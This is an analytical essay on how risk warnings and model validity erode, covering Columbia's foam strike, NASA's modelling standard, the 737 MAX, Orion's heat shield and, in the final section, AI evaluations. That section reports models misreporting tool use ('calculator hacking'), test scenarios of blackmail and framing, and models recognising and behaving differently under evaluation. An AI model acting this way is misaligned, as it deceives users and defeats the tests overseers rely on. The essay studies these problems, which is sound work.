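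Managers had formed their view a week earlier, before anyone had begun to analyse the strike. According to an entry in the Mission Evaluation Room's log at 4:28 p.m. on 17 January, the day engineers found the strike on film, the contractors would not work on the debris over the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. The reasons listed for "low concern" included the toughness of the RCC and an existing analysis showing that the shuttle could survive one re-entry with a hole in it. According to a note to the next shift, if the debris was foam, it shouldn't be a problem.

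Managers also received some warnings directly by e-mail rather than through slides. On 22 January, about an hour after NASA cancelled the pictures, Ham e-mailed Austin and another manager to ask whether they could say that shed foam, because of its low density, would never endanger the shuttle. Austin's reply began with "NO" in capitals and listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Schomburg also said no in a message to the other manager, explaining that a large enough piece could cause a hole to burn through the skin and destroy the shuttle, although he expected only a shallow gouge this time. The board concluded that managers understood the question they needed to answer but did little to answer it.

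Poor slides therefore explain little of the refusal to get pictures, but they may have mattered more on 24 January, eight days before re-entry. The board thought that McCormack took Boeing's analysis to be rigorous and quantitative, although the team had reported it as incomplete and uncertain. It also thought that the headings and bullets on the main chart emphasised what managers already believed. If the engineers had written in the chart's title that Crater was irrelevant to a piece this size, McCormack would have found it much harder to tell Ham's team that the official tool showed no burn-through. But the engineers would have had to believe this themselves, and on 27 January they all told a manager that they agreed there was no safety issue, although most still wanted pictures.

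Tufte later put more emphasis on faulty analysis and decisions than on slides. When NASA asked him to review its calculations of shuttle risk, he suggested that such mistakes on the ground accounted for about 1.3 of the programme's two losses. The figure is a guess, but his point was that the risk model covered the hardware and left out errors by the people who judged whether the hardware was safe.

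### "Similar in size"

A comparison with earlier foam debris also lost its meaning as it passed up to managers, though not because of slides. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, the shuttle Atlantis had lost foam from the same part of the tank. On 20 January, the Mission Evaluation Room's log described Columbia's debris as similar in size to that piece. The debris team told McCormack the same thing the next morning. At the 8:00 meeting on the 24th, Ham asked whether they had not seen pieces of this size before.

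The piece of foam from Atlantis measured about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, or 240 cubic inches. The debris team estimated Columbia's at 1,920 cubic inches, eight times as large, and the board later estimated it at 1,200, five times as large. The comparison in the log used only length, 20 inches give or take 10, a range that includes the Atlantis piece's 12 inches. An analyst who knew the volumes could have corrected the comparison. The two pieces also hit different places, a booster rocket on Atlantis's flight and the wing on Columbia's.

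Ham had grounds for her question, since the foam that Columbia lost in 1992 left a gap of 26 by 10 inches. But the word "similar" had an official consequence, because NASA classed problems as either "in family", meaning familiar and understood, or "out of family". Engineers at United Space Alliance had initially classed this strike as out of family. By 22 January a NASA safety manager at the Johnson Space Center, which ran the flight, had heard that it was in family. When a colleague at headquarters raised the possibility of pictures with him and with NASA's head of safety, neither man pursued it.

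### Why warnings shrink on the way up

Nobody in this chain appears to have concealed anything. Several theories may explain how a message can lose its caveats as honest people pass it on.

James March and Herbert Simon introduced the idea of uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). It happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient cannot check the reasoning, so has to decide how far to trust the source. Each such step removes some of the doubt and gives the person who drew the conclusion more influence over what everyone above them believes.

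McCormack did this openly when he told the meeting that he was "just jumping to the conclusion of all that". He had little choice, because the team's briefing at 7:00 took 40 minutes, even after the engineers had cut it to fit the schedule, and the same subject got about three minutes at 8:00. No large organisation could work if every manager had to read every calculation. The theory explains why a summary leaves things out, but not why this one left out the tool's range and kept the uncertainty about angles. Explaining that requires looking at what the people involved already believed and which doubts the engineers had presented as important.

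Writing about the Challenger launch, Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work keeps people from knowing what others know. Columbia offers many examples. The analysts did not know why managers had refused the request for pictures, and Ham said afterwards that she had not known the debris team wanted them. Boeing's experienced Crater users worked in California and had no part in the analysis. Information about the military cameras was classified.

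The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes the same process, writing that information gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it rises through a hierarchy. It found that people dropped information at each stage of NASA's preflight reviews because they had to be brief or needed to reach agreement. The board consulted Vaughan, among other academics, so the match between her theory and its conclusions is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

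Structural secrecy fits the debris team's confusion about the pictures very well but Ham's position less well, since Austin had written to her directly about the danger to the RCC and she could have telephoned Rocha at any time. The board similarly wrote that managers failed to hear the engineers' concerns partly because they did not ask or listen.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a third explanation in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. He suggested that confidence in a technology depends on how close people are to the work that produced the evidence for it. The people who do the work know its weak points, while those who rely on the results without having produced them are the most certain. Outsiders, particularly supporters of a rival technology, are the most doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty plotted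 against distance from the work dips in the middle.

The analyst who had reservations about Crater and the managers who heard about an official tool fit the first two positions on MacKenzie's curve. The engineers at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, who had no part in the analysis and worried about it, roughly fit the third. One of them, Bob Daugherty, asked a colleague on 28 January whether people were now just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". But Schomburg knew a great deal about tiles and was also one of the most confident people involved. He was not an expert on RCC, and the board found that neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two materials. He may have been close to the subject of tiles and in the trough on RCC. That reading is plausible, but the theory is hard to prove wrong if we can choose a person's position after seeing how confident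 he was. MacKenzie's curve was a sketch of a general pattern, not a measurement.

### Experiments on messages and near misses

Case studies of accidents have a weakness as evidence for such theories, because nobody investigates the many meetings where a warning was lost and no accident followed. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem but involve much simpler situations.

In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) tested how information about a risk changes as it passes through chains of ten volunteers. The first person in each chain read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed it with the second, who then talked to the third, and so on. The information became shorter and less accurate along the chains, and the messages in different chains grew increasingly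 different. People passed on their impression of the danger more reliably than the facts, because they tended to select and reshape the facts to fit their own view. In computer simulations based on this behaviour, small initial biases grew as the message spread, even when the original information contradicted them.

This resembles what happened on Columbia, where the verdict of "no safety-of-flight issue" was passed on at every step but the figure of 640 was lost. The chain at NASA was much shorter, at three or four steps, but its members shared a bias from the start. The experiment also shows that losing detail does not always make a message more reassuring, since the same process could exaggerate a danger in a group that was already worried. The volunteers were talking to strangers about a subject for which they had no responsibility, whereas NASA's engineers could have attached their calculations.

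Daugherty, at Langley, was worried about the strike but still shared his results selectively. He arranged simulations of a shuttle landing with two flat tires, which he thought the strike might cause. They suggested that the crew could survive, though the malfunction would be very serious. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of engineers at Johnson, including Rocha, but sent the most unfavourable scenario only to his own managers and a few others. None of this reached Ham's team.

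*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) compared people who knew of earlier lucky escapes with people who did not. In one scenario, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Both groups had the same information about the chance of damage, but those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, because the earlier escapes made the danger feel smaller.

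Lowering one's estimate of a risk after a harmless outcome can be reasonable, so the result does not by itself show that people were irrational. The change is justified only if there have been enough harmless outcomes. The argument for flying on after the Atlantis strike relied on 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam. Ham called that reasoning "lousy" in an e-mail on 21 January, though she had not challenged it at the review where NASA accepted it.

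Most of those 112 flights were irrelevant, because they could not show what a large piece of foam would do unless one had come off. At the time NASA knew of only four earlier losses from the part of the tank that shed Columbia's foam, in 1983, 1990, 1992 and 2002. If each such loss had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all four would be

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

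or about two in three. Four escapes were therefore compatible with a risk that nobody at NASA would have accepted. When the board had NASA search its film archive, it found two more losses that nobody had noticed, both on earlier flights of Columbia. Surviving six would still happen slightly more often than not. The film was good enough to judge on only 72 flights, and the foam had come off on seven of them, including Columbia's last, so there were probably others that no one will ever count.

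## NASA's modelling standard, the 737 MAX and the Orion heat shield, 2008 to 2026

Most of the Columbia board's recommendations concerned the shuttle, but NASA's administrator then asked a group called the Diaz team to identify the findings that applied to the whole agency. One result was a common standard for developing and documenting models, according to the paper *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues. The standard responds to Action 4 of the team's report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004). NASA issued an interim version in December 2006 and the first full version, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008.

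### What the standard requires

The current revision, 7009B, dates from March 2024 and contains 43 requirements. NASA wrote them for every kind of model, so they specify what a project must establish and report and leave the methods to specialists in each field.

A project starts by rating how critical a model is, based on the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the model influences that decision. The project should later require higher scores for more critical models.

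The standard defines permissible use as the purposes for which a model is formally allowed. Anyone who proposes a particular use has to assess whether the model is good enough for it. The standard also distinguishes the domain of validation from the model's limits, the much wider bounds within which it still produces an answer. Crater, the formula for debris damage to shuttle tiles, had hardly any limits, because it gives a damage depth for a piece of foam of any size. Engineers may extrapolate beyond the domain of validation, so the standard would have allowed what Boeing's analysts did in 2003, provided they made the extrapolation obvious.

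The credibility assessment has eleven factors, of which five describe the model itself and six describe a particular set of results. Revision B split what had been a single assessment into these two parts. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a glossary entry from the software company Validas, the levels run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, level 4 means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full range of operation.

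Finally, the analyst has to give the decision maker the results, their uncertainty, the outcome of the assessments, and a warning if the model ran outside its limits.

Many of the requirements in NASA's modelling standard only oblige people to record whether they did something. A project that never validated its model could comply by recording that fact, and anyone who skips a requirement has to give a reason. The standard therefore does more to preserve caveats than to ensure that models are good.

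### Crater's scores

The standard did not exist in 2003. The author, not NASA, assigned the scores below by roughly applying the standard's scale to the way engineers used Crater during Columbia's flight that year.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The model* | | |
| Data pedigree | 2 | Known tests with foam and ice, all with small pieces |
| Verification | 3 | A short equation that anyone can check by hand |
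| Validation | 2 | Compared with small shots at single tiles, where it usually predicted too much damage |
| Technical review | 2 | NASA and Boeing had approved it for small debris |
| Development process | 1 | Engineers had set an approved range, but nothing stopped a user from leaving it |
| *The results* | | |
| Use assessment | 0 | The foam was at least 400 times larger than any in the tests |
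| Input pedigree | 1 | Size and angle came from film without a clear view of the impact |
| Uncertainty | 1 | Analysts ran several cases but gave no error for the formula itself |
| Robustness | 1 | The predicted crater depended on an extrapolated threshold speed |
| Technical review | 1 | The most experienced users took no part |
| Process of use | 1 | The analyst had used the tool twice, on a team without official status |

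Someone else could easily move most of these scores up or down by one, especially those for how NASA reviewed and managed Crater's development, because there is little public information about it. The zero is much harder to dispute. The mean of all eleven scores is 1.4, which would hide the zero and make Crater look mediocre. The five scores for the model average 2, and the six for the results average 0.8.

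A score of zero under the standard might have reached Columbia's senior managers more reliably than the warning in the last two lines of a slide did. Don McCormack, who briefed them, would have had to say that no evidence supported using their official tool, Crater, for this job. But the debris team had already discounted Crater's alarming output, and it cleared the wing's leading edge by arguing that foam is softer than ice. The standard scores models, so it would not have scored that judgement.

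### Has the standard changed any decisions?

There is little public evidence that NASA's modelling standard has worked. NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions, but it binds a programme only if the programme adopts it. Even then, managers can adjust individual requirements with a technical authority's approval. A critic could fairly say that the projects that most need the standard are the most likely to opt out.

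NASA revised the standard in 2016 and 2024. It also revised the companion handbook (NASA, 2025), adding guidance on applying the standard to artificial intelligence models and an appendix on statements of use. These revisions are evidence that people at the agency find the standard worth maintaining, but showing that it works would require a decision that changed because of a low score. NASA did not mention a score in its public explanation of its most disputed recent decision, to fly astronauts behind the Orion capsule's heat shield.

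### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

To judge how dangerous a failure is, aircraft makers have to model the pilots as well as the machine. They assume that the crew will notice the failure within a certain time and respond in a certain way. Boeing's assumption was wrong for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

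The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some steep manoeuvres they helped to lift the nose, so the pilot's control column became lighter when regulations require it to become heavier. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted without any command from the pilot when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle.

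The version of MCAS that Boeing first assessed also needed a high g-force reading before it would act, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft needed the same help at low speed, where the tail has less effect. Boeing therefore raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's full nose-down travel, and dropped the g-force condition. After that, one faulty sensor was enough to set the system off.

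The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told reporters in 2019 that the change had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

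Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it within about four seconds. The figure followed federal guidance on testing such failures and matched the time pilots typically took in Boeing's own simulator sessions. In 2012, however, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, and the company's engineers recorded the result as catastrophic. The US House transportation committee made this public in its investigation of the 737 MAX crashes.

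Slow reactions mattered much more after 2016, when the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit in just over two seconds, and a pilot who reacted after ten seconds would have faced the same displacement as one who reacted after four. Under the new limit, the stabiliser would have moved 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten. If the sensor was still wrong, MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting.

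The simulator sessions were easier than the real failure in another way. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the stabiliser moving, but not to a faulty sensor that set off other warnings at the same time. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight before the crew lost control.

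Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but proved incorrect. They listed eight other contributing factors, including a badly calibrated sensor and manuals that did not mention MCAS, so the reaction time is only part of the explanation. The assumption also had some basis, since the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. But a typical reaction time is the wrong quantity to rely on, because safety depends on how the slowest crews perform at their worst, and sessions with one failure at a time could not measure that.

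By the time the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could resist with the column, so the aircraft's safety now depends much less on how quickly the pilots react.

### A milder flight that did more damage

NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, on 11 December 2022. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that material had chipped away from the heat shield in more than 100 places. Engineers had predicted that the charred surface would melt and wear away, but it cracked and broke off in fragments, which could have been large enough to disable a parachute. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature throughout, and NASA said a crew would have been safe.

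The shield is made of Avcoat, an epoxy resin containing silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. Heat breaks down the resin, which leaves a layer of char on the outside and releases gas. The gas carries much of the heat away as it escapes through the char, which *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) compares to sweating. Apollo's capsules also used Avcoat, but workers injected it by hand into a honeycomb with more than 360,000 cells. For Artemis I, NASA switched to 186 separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect. Avcoat's good record came from the earlier version, as was also the case with the welded joint that cracked at Northridge.

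Orion also returned on a different path, a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, rises out of it and then descends for good. This lets it reach landing sites much farther away. Before the flight, NASA had tested Avcoat for this kind of entry in arc jets, machines that blast a sample with electrically heated gas. But according to NASA, the tests used much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight.

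Engineers would normally call a hotter test conservative. Here it was easier on the material, because fast heating produced a porous char that let the gas out. On the real flight the heating eased between the two dips. Char formed more slowly while the hot material underneath went on producing gas, and the pressure rose until the Avcoat cracked. The usual law for slow flow through a porous material shows how this can happen:

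pressure difference ∝ gas flow × thickness ÷ permeability

If, to use invented figures, milder heating halved the gas flow but left the material ten times less permeable, the pressure difference would be five times larger. A test that heats the material more than flight does can therefore produce far too small a pressure difference.

NASA's evidence for this cause is good. Its teams ran 121 tests after the flight and cut about 200 samples from the returned shield. Engineers knew before launch that a few areas of the shield were permeable, and these areas neither cracked nor lost char. NASA also heated a block that was permeable in only one half, which helped confirm the explanation. Tests in an improved arc jet reproduced the cracking under conditions close to those of the flight.

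None of these tests used a whole heat shield. Before the landing, Artemis I mission manager Mike Sarafin had told reporters that no facility on Earth could reproduce re-entry with a shield that size, The Space Review reported.

### Keeping the shield and changing the path

NASA had already fitted the next capsule with the same kind of shield, and replacing it would have delayed a mission already years behind schedule. In December 2024 the agency decided to keep the shield and change the re-entry. If gas built up because the capsule spent too long in mild heating, a shorter, steeper descent should leave less time for the buildup. Marín reports that the new path, which NASA called "lofted" instead of "skip", was meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. It also left NASA much less flexibility, since the distance Orion could cover after meeting the atmosphere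 fell from about 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775.

NASA's inspector general warned in May 2024 that a new re-entry path could worsen the char loss or introduce new failures, and that NASA could not be sure of reducing the risk unless it understood these effects. NASA's investigation of the cause addressed part of this warning. An independent review team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, agreed with NASA's explanation.

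### Camarda's objections

The most persistent critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited him to a meeting at headquarters. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), Camarda complains that he had only one day to read the technical documents beforehand, and that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final.

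Camarda's main technical objection was to the Crack Indicator Tool, a program that engineers used to judge when Avcoat would crack. They had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across, while Orion's shield is a curved dish 16.5 feet wide. The tool estimates whether a crack will start, but not whether it will grow or whether a large piece will break away, as happened on Artemis I. Camarda compared it with Crater and with the O-ring erosion model used before Challenger. He argued that nobody could call such a tool conservative about a kind of failure it did not represent.

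That argument is sound, and it also applies to the steel bar, but NASA had evidence besides the tool. Some of the post-flight tests used full-size blocks, which must be about a foot across, since a shield has 186 of them. Camarda also concedes that the more complete physical model he favoured, built by a retired NASA researcher, could not predict the loss of large pieces either. No one had a validated model of the failure, so NASA was relying on its understanding of the cause and on a change that should work if that understanding was right.

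He also disputed that understanding. According to a chart he found in a report by NASA's own engineering safety centre, 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before the pause that NASA blamed. He argued that a different path would therefore "do little to prevent spallation", the breaking away of material. He added that the Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the first, and that permeability varied within a single block by a factor of 1,000 or more, which made the gas pressure nearly impossible to calculate.

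Camarda's most troubling claim is that Avcoat blocks cracked and shed material in an arc-jet test in 2019, three years before Artemis I, and that engineers dismissed the result. When he raised this at the meeting, a senior official answered that hindsight is 20/20. If Camarda's account is right, the warning resembles the fractured welds that researchers explained away before Northridge. But his comparisons are not always careful. He writes that Crater was extrapolated to 6,000 times the tested size for Columbia, while the accident board put the figure at 400.

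Other specialists disagreed about the size of the risk. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer, put the chance of the shield failing at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, though he expected the mission to succeed. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who took part in the review of the Artemis I shield, called the risk acceptable.

### NASA's reply

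Berger (2026) reported in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that Isaacman expressed "full confidence" in the shield after briefings from senior managers and a half-day review with outside experts. The day before re-entry, Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said the engineering, the Artemis I flight data, the ground tests and the analysis all supported this confidence, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*.

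NASA also argued that the capsule had some margin of safety if Avcoat broke away. At the January meeting, engineers supported this with a torch test of the composite structure underneath the shield. Camarda dismissed this as a last resort. The test was a reasonable kind of evidence because it addressed what would happen if the crack predictions were wrong, but heating a sample with a torch is very different from re-entry at 25,000 miles an hour.

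The review's unanimity is hard to interpret. Hill acknowledges in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that two members at first opposed flying the shield as built, and says they changed their minds because of the depth of NASA's testing, after arguments "sentence by sentence". Camarda says the review's leader had told members early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. Both accounts can be true, in which case readers could not have learned from the report how much doubt there had been, even if NASA had not redacted most of the text.

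### What came back in April 2026

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April 2026. Early inspections showed that much less char had broken off the heat shield than on Artemis I, and NASA said this was consistent with the arc-jet tests it had run since that flight.

NASA (2026) confirmed on 15 October that the shield had performed as expected. Inspectors counted nine places where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that the agency credited the shorter path with cutting both cracking and char loss to a tenth. Teams began removing samples and X-raying the shield in August and had not finished. Marín adds that inspectors saw no repeat of another surprise from Artemis I, erosion around the bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module.

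Speaking as a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, Hill called the shield's condition "highly satisfying" in *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). He had also led the review that endorsed the decision, so his praise is not an independent check on it.

### How much one landing proves

As with the shuttle's early flights, a safe return says very little about whether the risk was acceptable. Imagine someone who, before the flight, thought it equally likely that the chance of disaster was 1 in 5, Pope's highest figure, or 1 in 1,000, an invented figure for a confident engineer. The crew would come home safely 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second. After the landing, the probability of the lower risk should be

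0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56

up from 0.5. Replacing Pope's highest figure with his lowest, 1 in 50, moves it only to about 0.505. It would take 149 safe flights in a row to be 95 per cent confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the risk was below 1 in 50. Pope himself had expected the mission to succeed, so the landing did not contradict him.

Artemis I had landed safely too, and nobody at NASA took that as proof that its shield was sound.

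The inspection is more informative than the landing because the two sides had expected different results from it. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first dip, Camarda's percentages imply that about 40 of the 103 places should have remained. The estimate is rough because his percentages cover only the larger pieces, but it is far above the nine found. The result is good evidence against his claim that changing the path would do little, and it supports NASA's account of the cause.

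The shield's performance is weaker evidence about the decision to fly a crew. Camarda's complaint that NASA flew people without a validated way to predict the loss of large pieces was true at launch, and the good outcome does not show that the risk was justified. NASA did have a tested explanation, and the shield behaved as that explanation implied. But the agency could have obtained the same evidence by flying the new path without a crew, as Camarda had wanted, though this would have taken more time and money.

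The count of nine also carries the risk seen with the shuttle's O-rings, that damage the design did not allow for comes to be accepted as normal. Engineers had designed the char to wear away without breaking off in pieces, so nine losses look good only in comparison with 103. If nine became the accepted standard, twelve on a later flight would look like a small change.

From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use a more permeable Avcoat, which Hill expects to prevent char loss and restore much of the lost range. The new blocks have not yet returned from the Moon, and the nine marks on the Artemis II shield are evidence about the version that NASA plans to retire.

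## How far AI evaluation results reach beyond the tests, 2023 to 2026

NASA checked its prediction for Orion's heat shield by flying the capsule and examining the damage afterwards. AI developers make similar predictions before each release, based on evaluations whose results they publish in a document called a system card. Millions of people then use the model, but developers seldom publish a comparison between how it behaved and what the tests led them to expect.

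The word "model" can be confusing here because in AI it means the thing being tested, such as the program behind a chatbot. The evaluation is the counterpart of the formula for the steel bar, since people use its results to predict untested behaviour.

Suppose an AI model gives dangerous instructions in none of 10,000 tests. A developer who concludes that it will rarely give them to the public is assuming that the graders noticed every failure, that the test requests resemble the public's, that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, and that the released product is the one the staff tested. These assumptions can fail in the same four ways as an engineer's: the scale is much larger, the tests left out a mechanism, the method is applied where nobody has checked it, or the version has changed.

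The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that current methods give unreliable assessments of both what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most capable models can sign to show that they comply with EU law, nevertheless depends on such methods. It requires evaluations to have external validity, which engineers would call validation, meaning that the results must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test environment.

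### What 10,000 clean tests can show

If an AI model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

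If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

Even this weak guarantee holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and many evaluations consist of variations on a few situations. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's description of one suite as "many similar variants of three core scenarios", which tested whether the AI model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. If the variants of each scenario tend to pass or fail together, 10,000 passes may provide little more evidence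 than three. At 95 per cent confidence, three independent passes are compatible with any failure rate up to 63 per cent. The seven experts' predictions for MIT's test embankment were also not independent tests, because they all concerned the same event.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Developers can learn more from each test than whether the AI model passed or failed. A model's replies vary, so it may refuse a request once but comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

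Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers therefore asked how the highest one grows with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a pattern, and they found it in much of their data:

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n requests, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test set.

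Suppose, to use invented figures, that the request most likely to work has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 requests. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Each further tenfold increase in requests takes off another quarter, so p is about 0.6 per cent at 10,000 requests, 2 per cent at 100,000 and 5 per cent at a million. A developer who had seen only the first 1,000 requests, none of which worked on the first try, could forecast that the most successful of a million requests would work about one time in twenty.

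The researchers tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used another AI model to write 100,000 requests for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger, although most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones, underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, while the researchers' method did so in 34 per cent.

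Jones and colleagues forecast behavior for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they tested, and the test requests always came from the same source as the ones they were predicting. Going from 1,000 tests to 100 million daily uses would be a 100,000-fold increase. They think the method could extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. They have a better reason to extrapolate than the engineers who used Crater did, because the pattern follows from extreme value theory. But the theory does not cover people who write a new kind of request after seeing how the AI model responds, and the paper does not study such changes.

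### Predictions compared with real use

OpenAI has published one of the few direct comparisons between predictions made from tests and behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing banned sexual content. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations.

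The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, much as Roy and Oberkampf recommend for engineering models. However, the researchers had updated their method after the model's release. The predictions for the earlier releases were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual evaluation, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier AI models misbehave, was right 54 per cent of the time on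 the same categories, little better than chance.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents the step as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. Without the differences in the simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Similarly, Orion's arc-jet tests used the right heat-shield material but the wrong heating. OpenAI has since changed the part of the simulation that the researchers suspected.

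One hypothesis the researchers registered in advance was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation did not beat that forecast, a result OpenAI's summary hardly mentions. The simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9.

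The predictions also apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The main study leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and access through other companies' software. The method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still mean 500 cases a day at 100 million messages a day. However, the study does validate the predictions for common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, which shows that some test results hold in actual use.

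Researchers outside the company can do a weaker version of this. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The increase is surprisingly small for conversations that were two or three years old.

### Tests that an AI model can recognise

An AI model can behave differently when it is being tested, because the text of an evaluation often contains signs that it is one. Researchers call the recognition of such signs evaluation awareness. A steel bar, by contrast, stretches by the same amount whether or not an engineer is measuring it. In engineering terms, evaluation awareness is a new mechanism that separates tests from real use, and running more tests does not remove that separation.

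Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 AI models could tell evaluations from real use. They showed each one 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange looked like part of a benchmark. The score is the chance that an AI model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest AI model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

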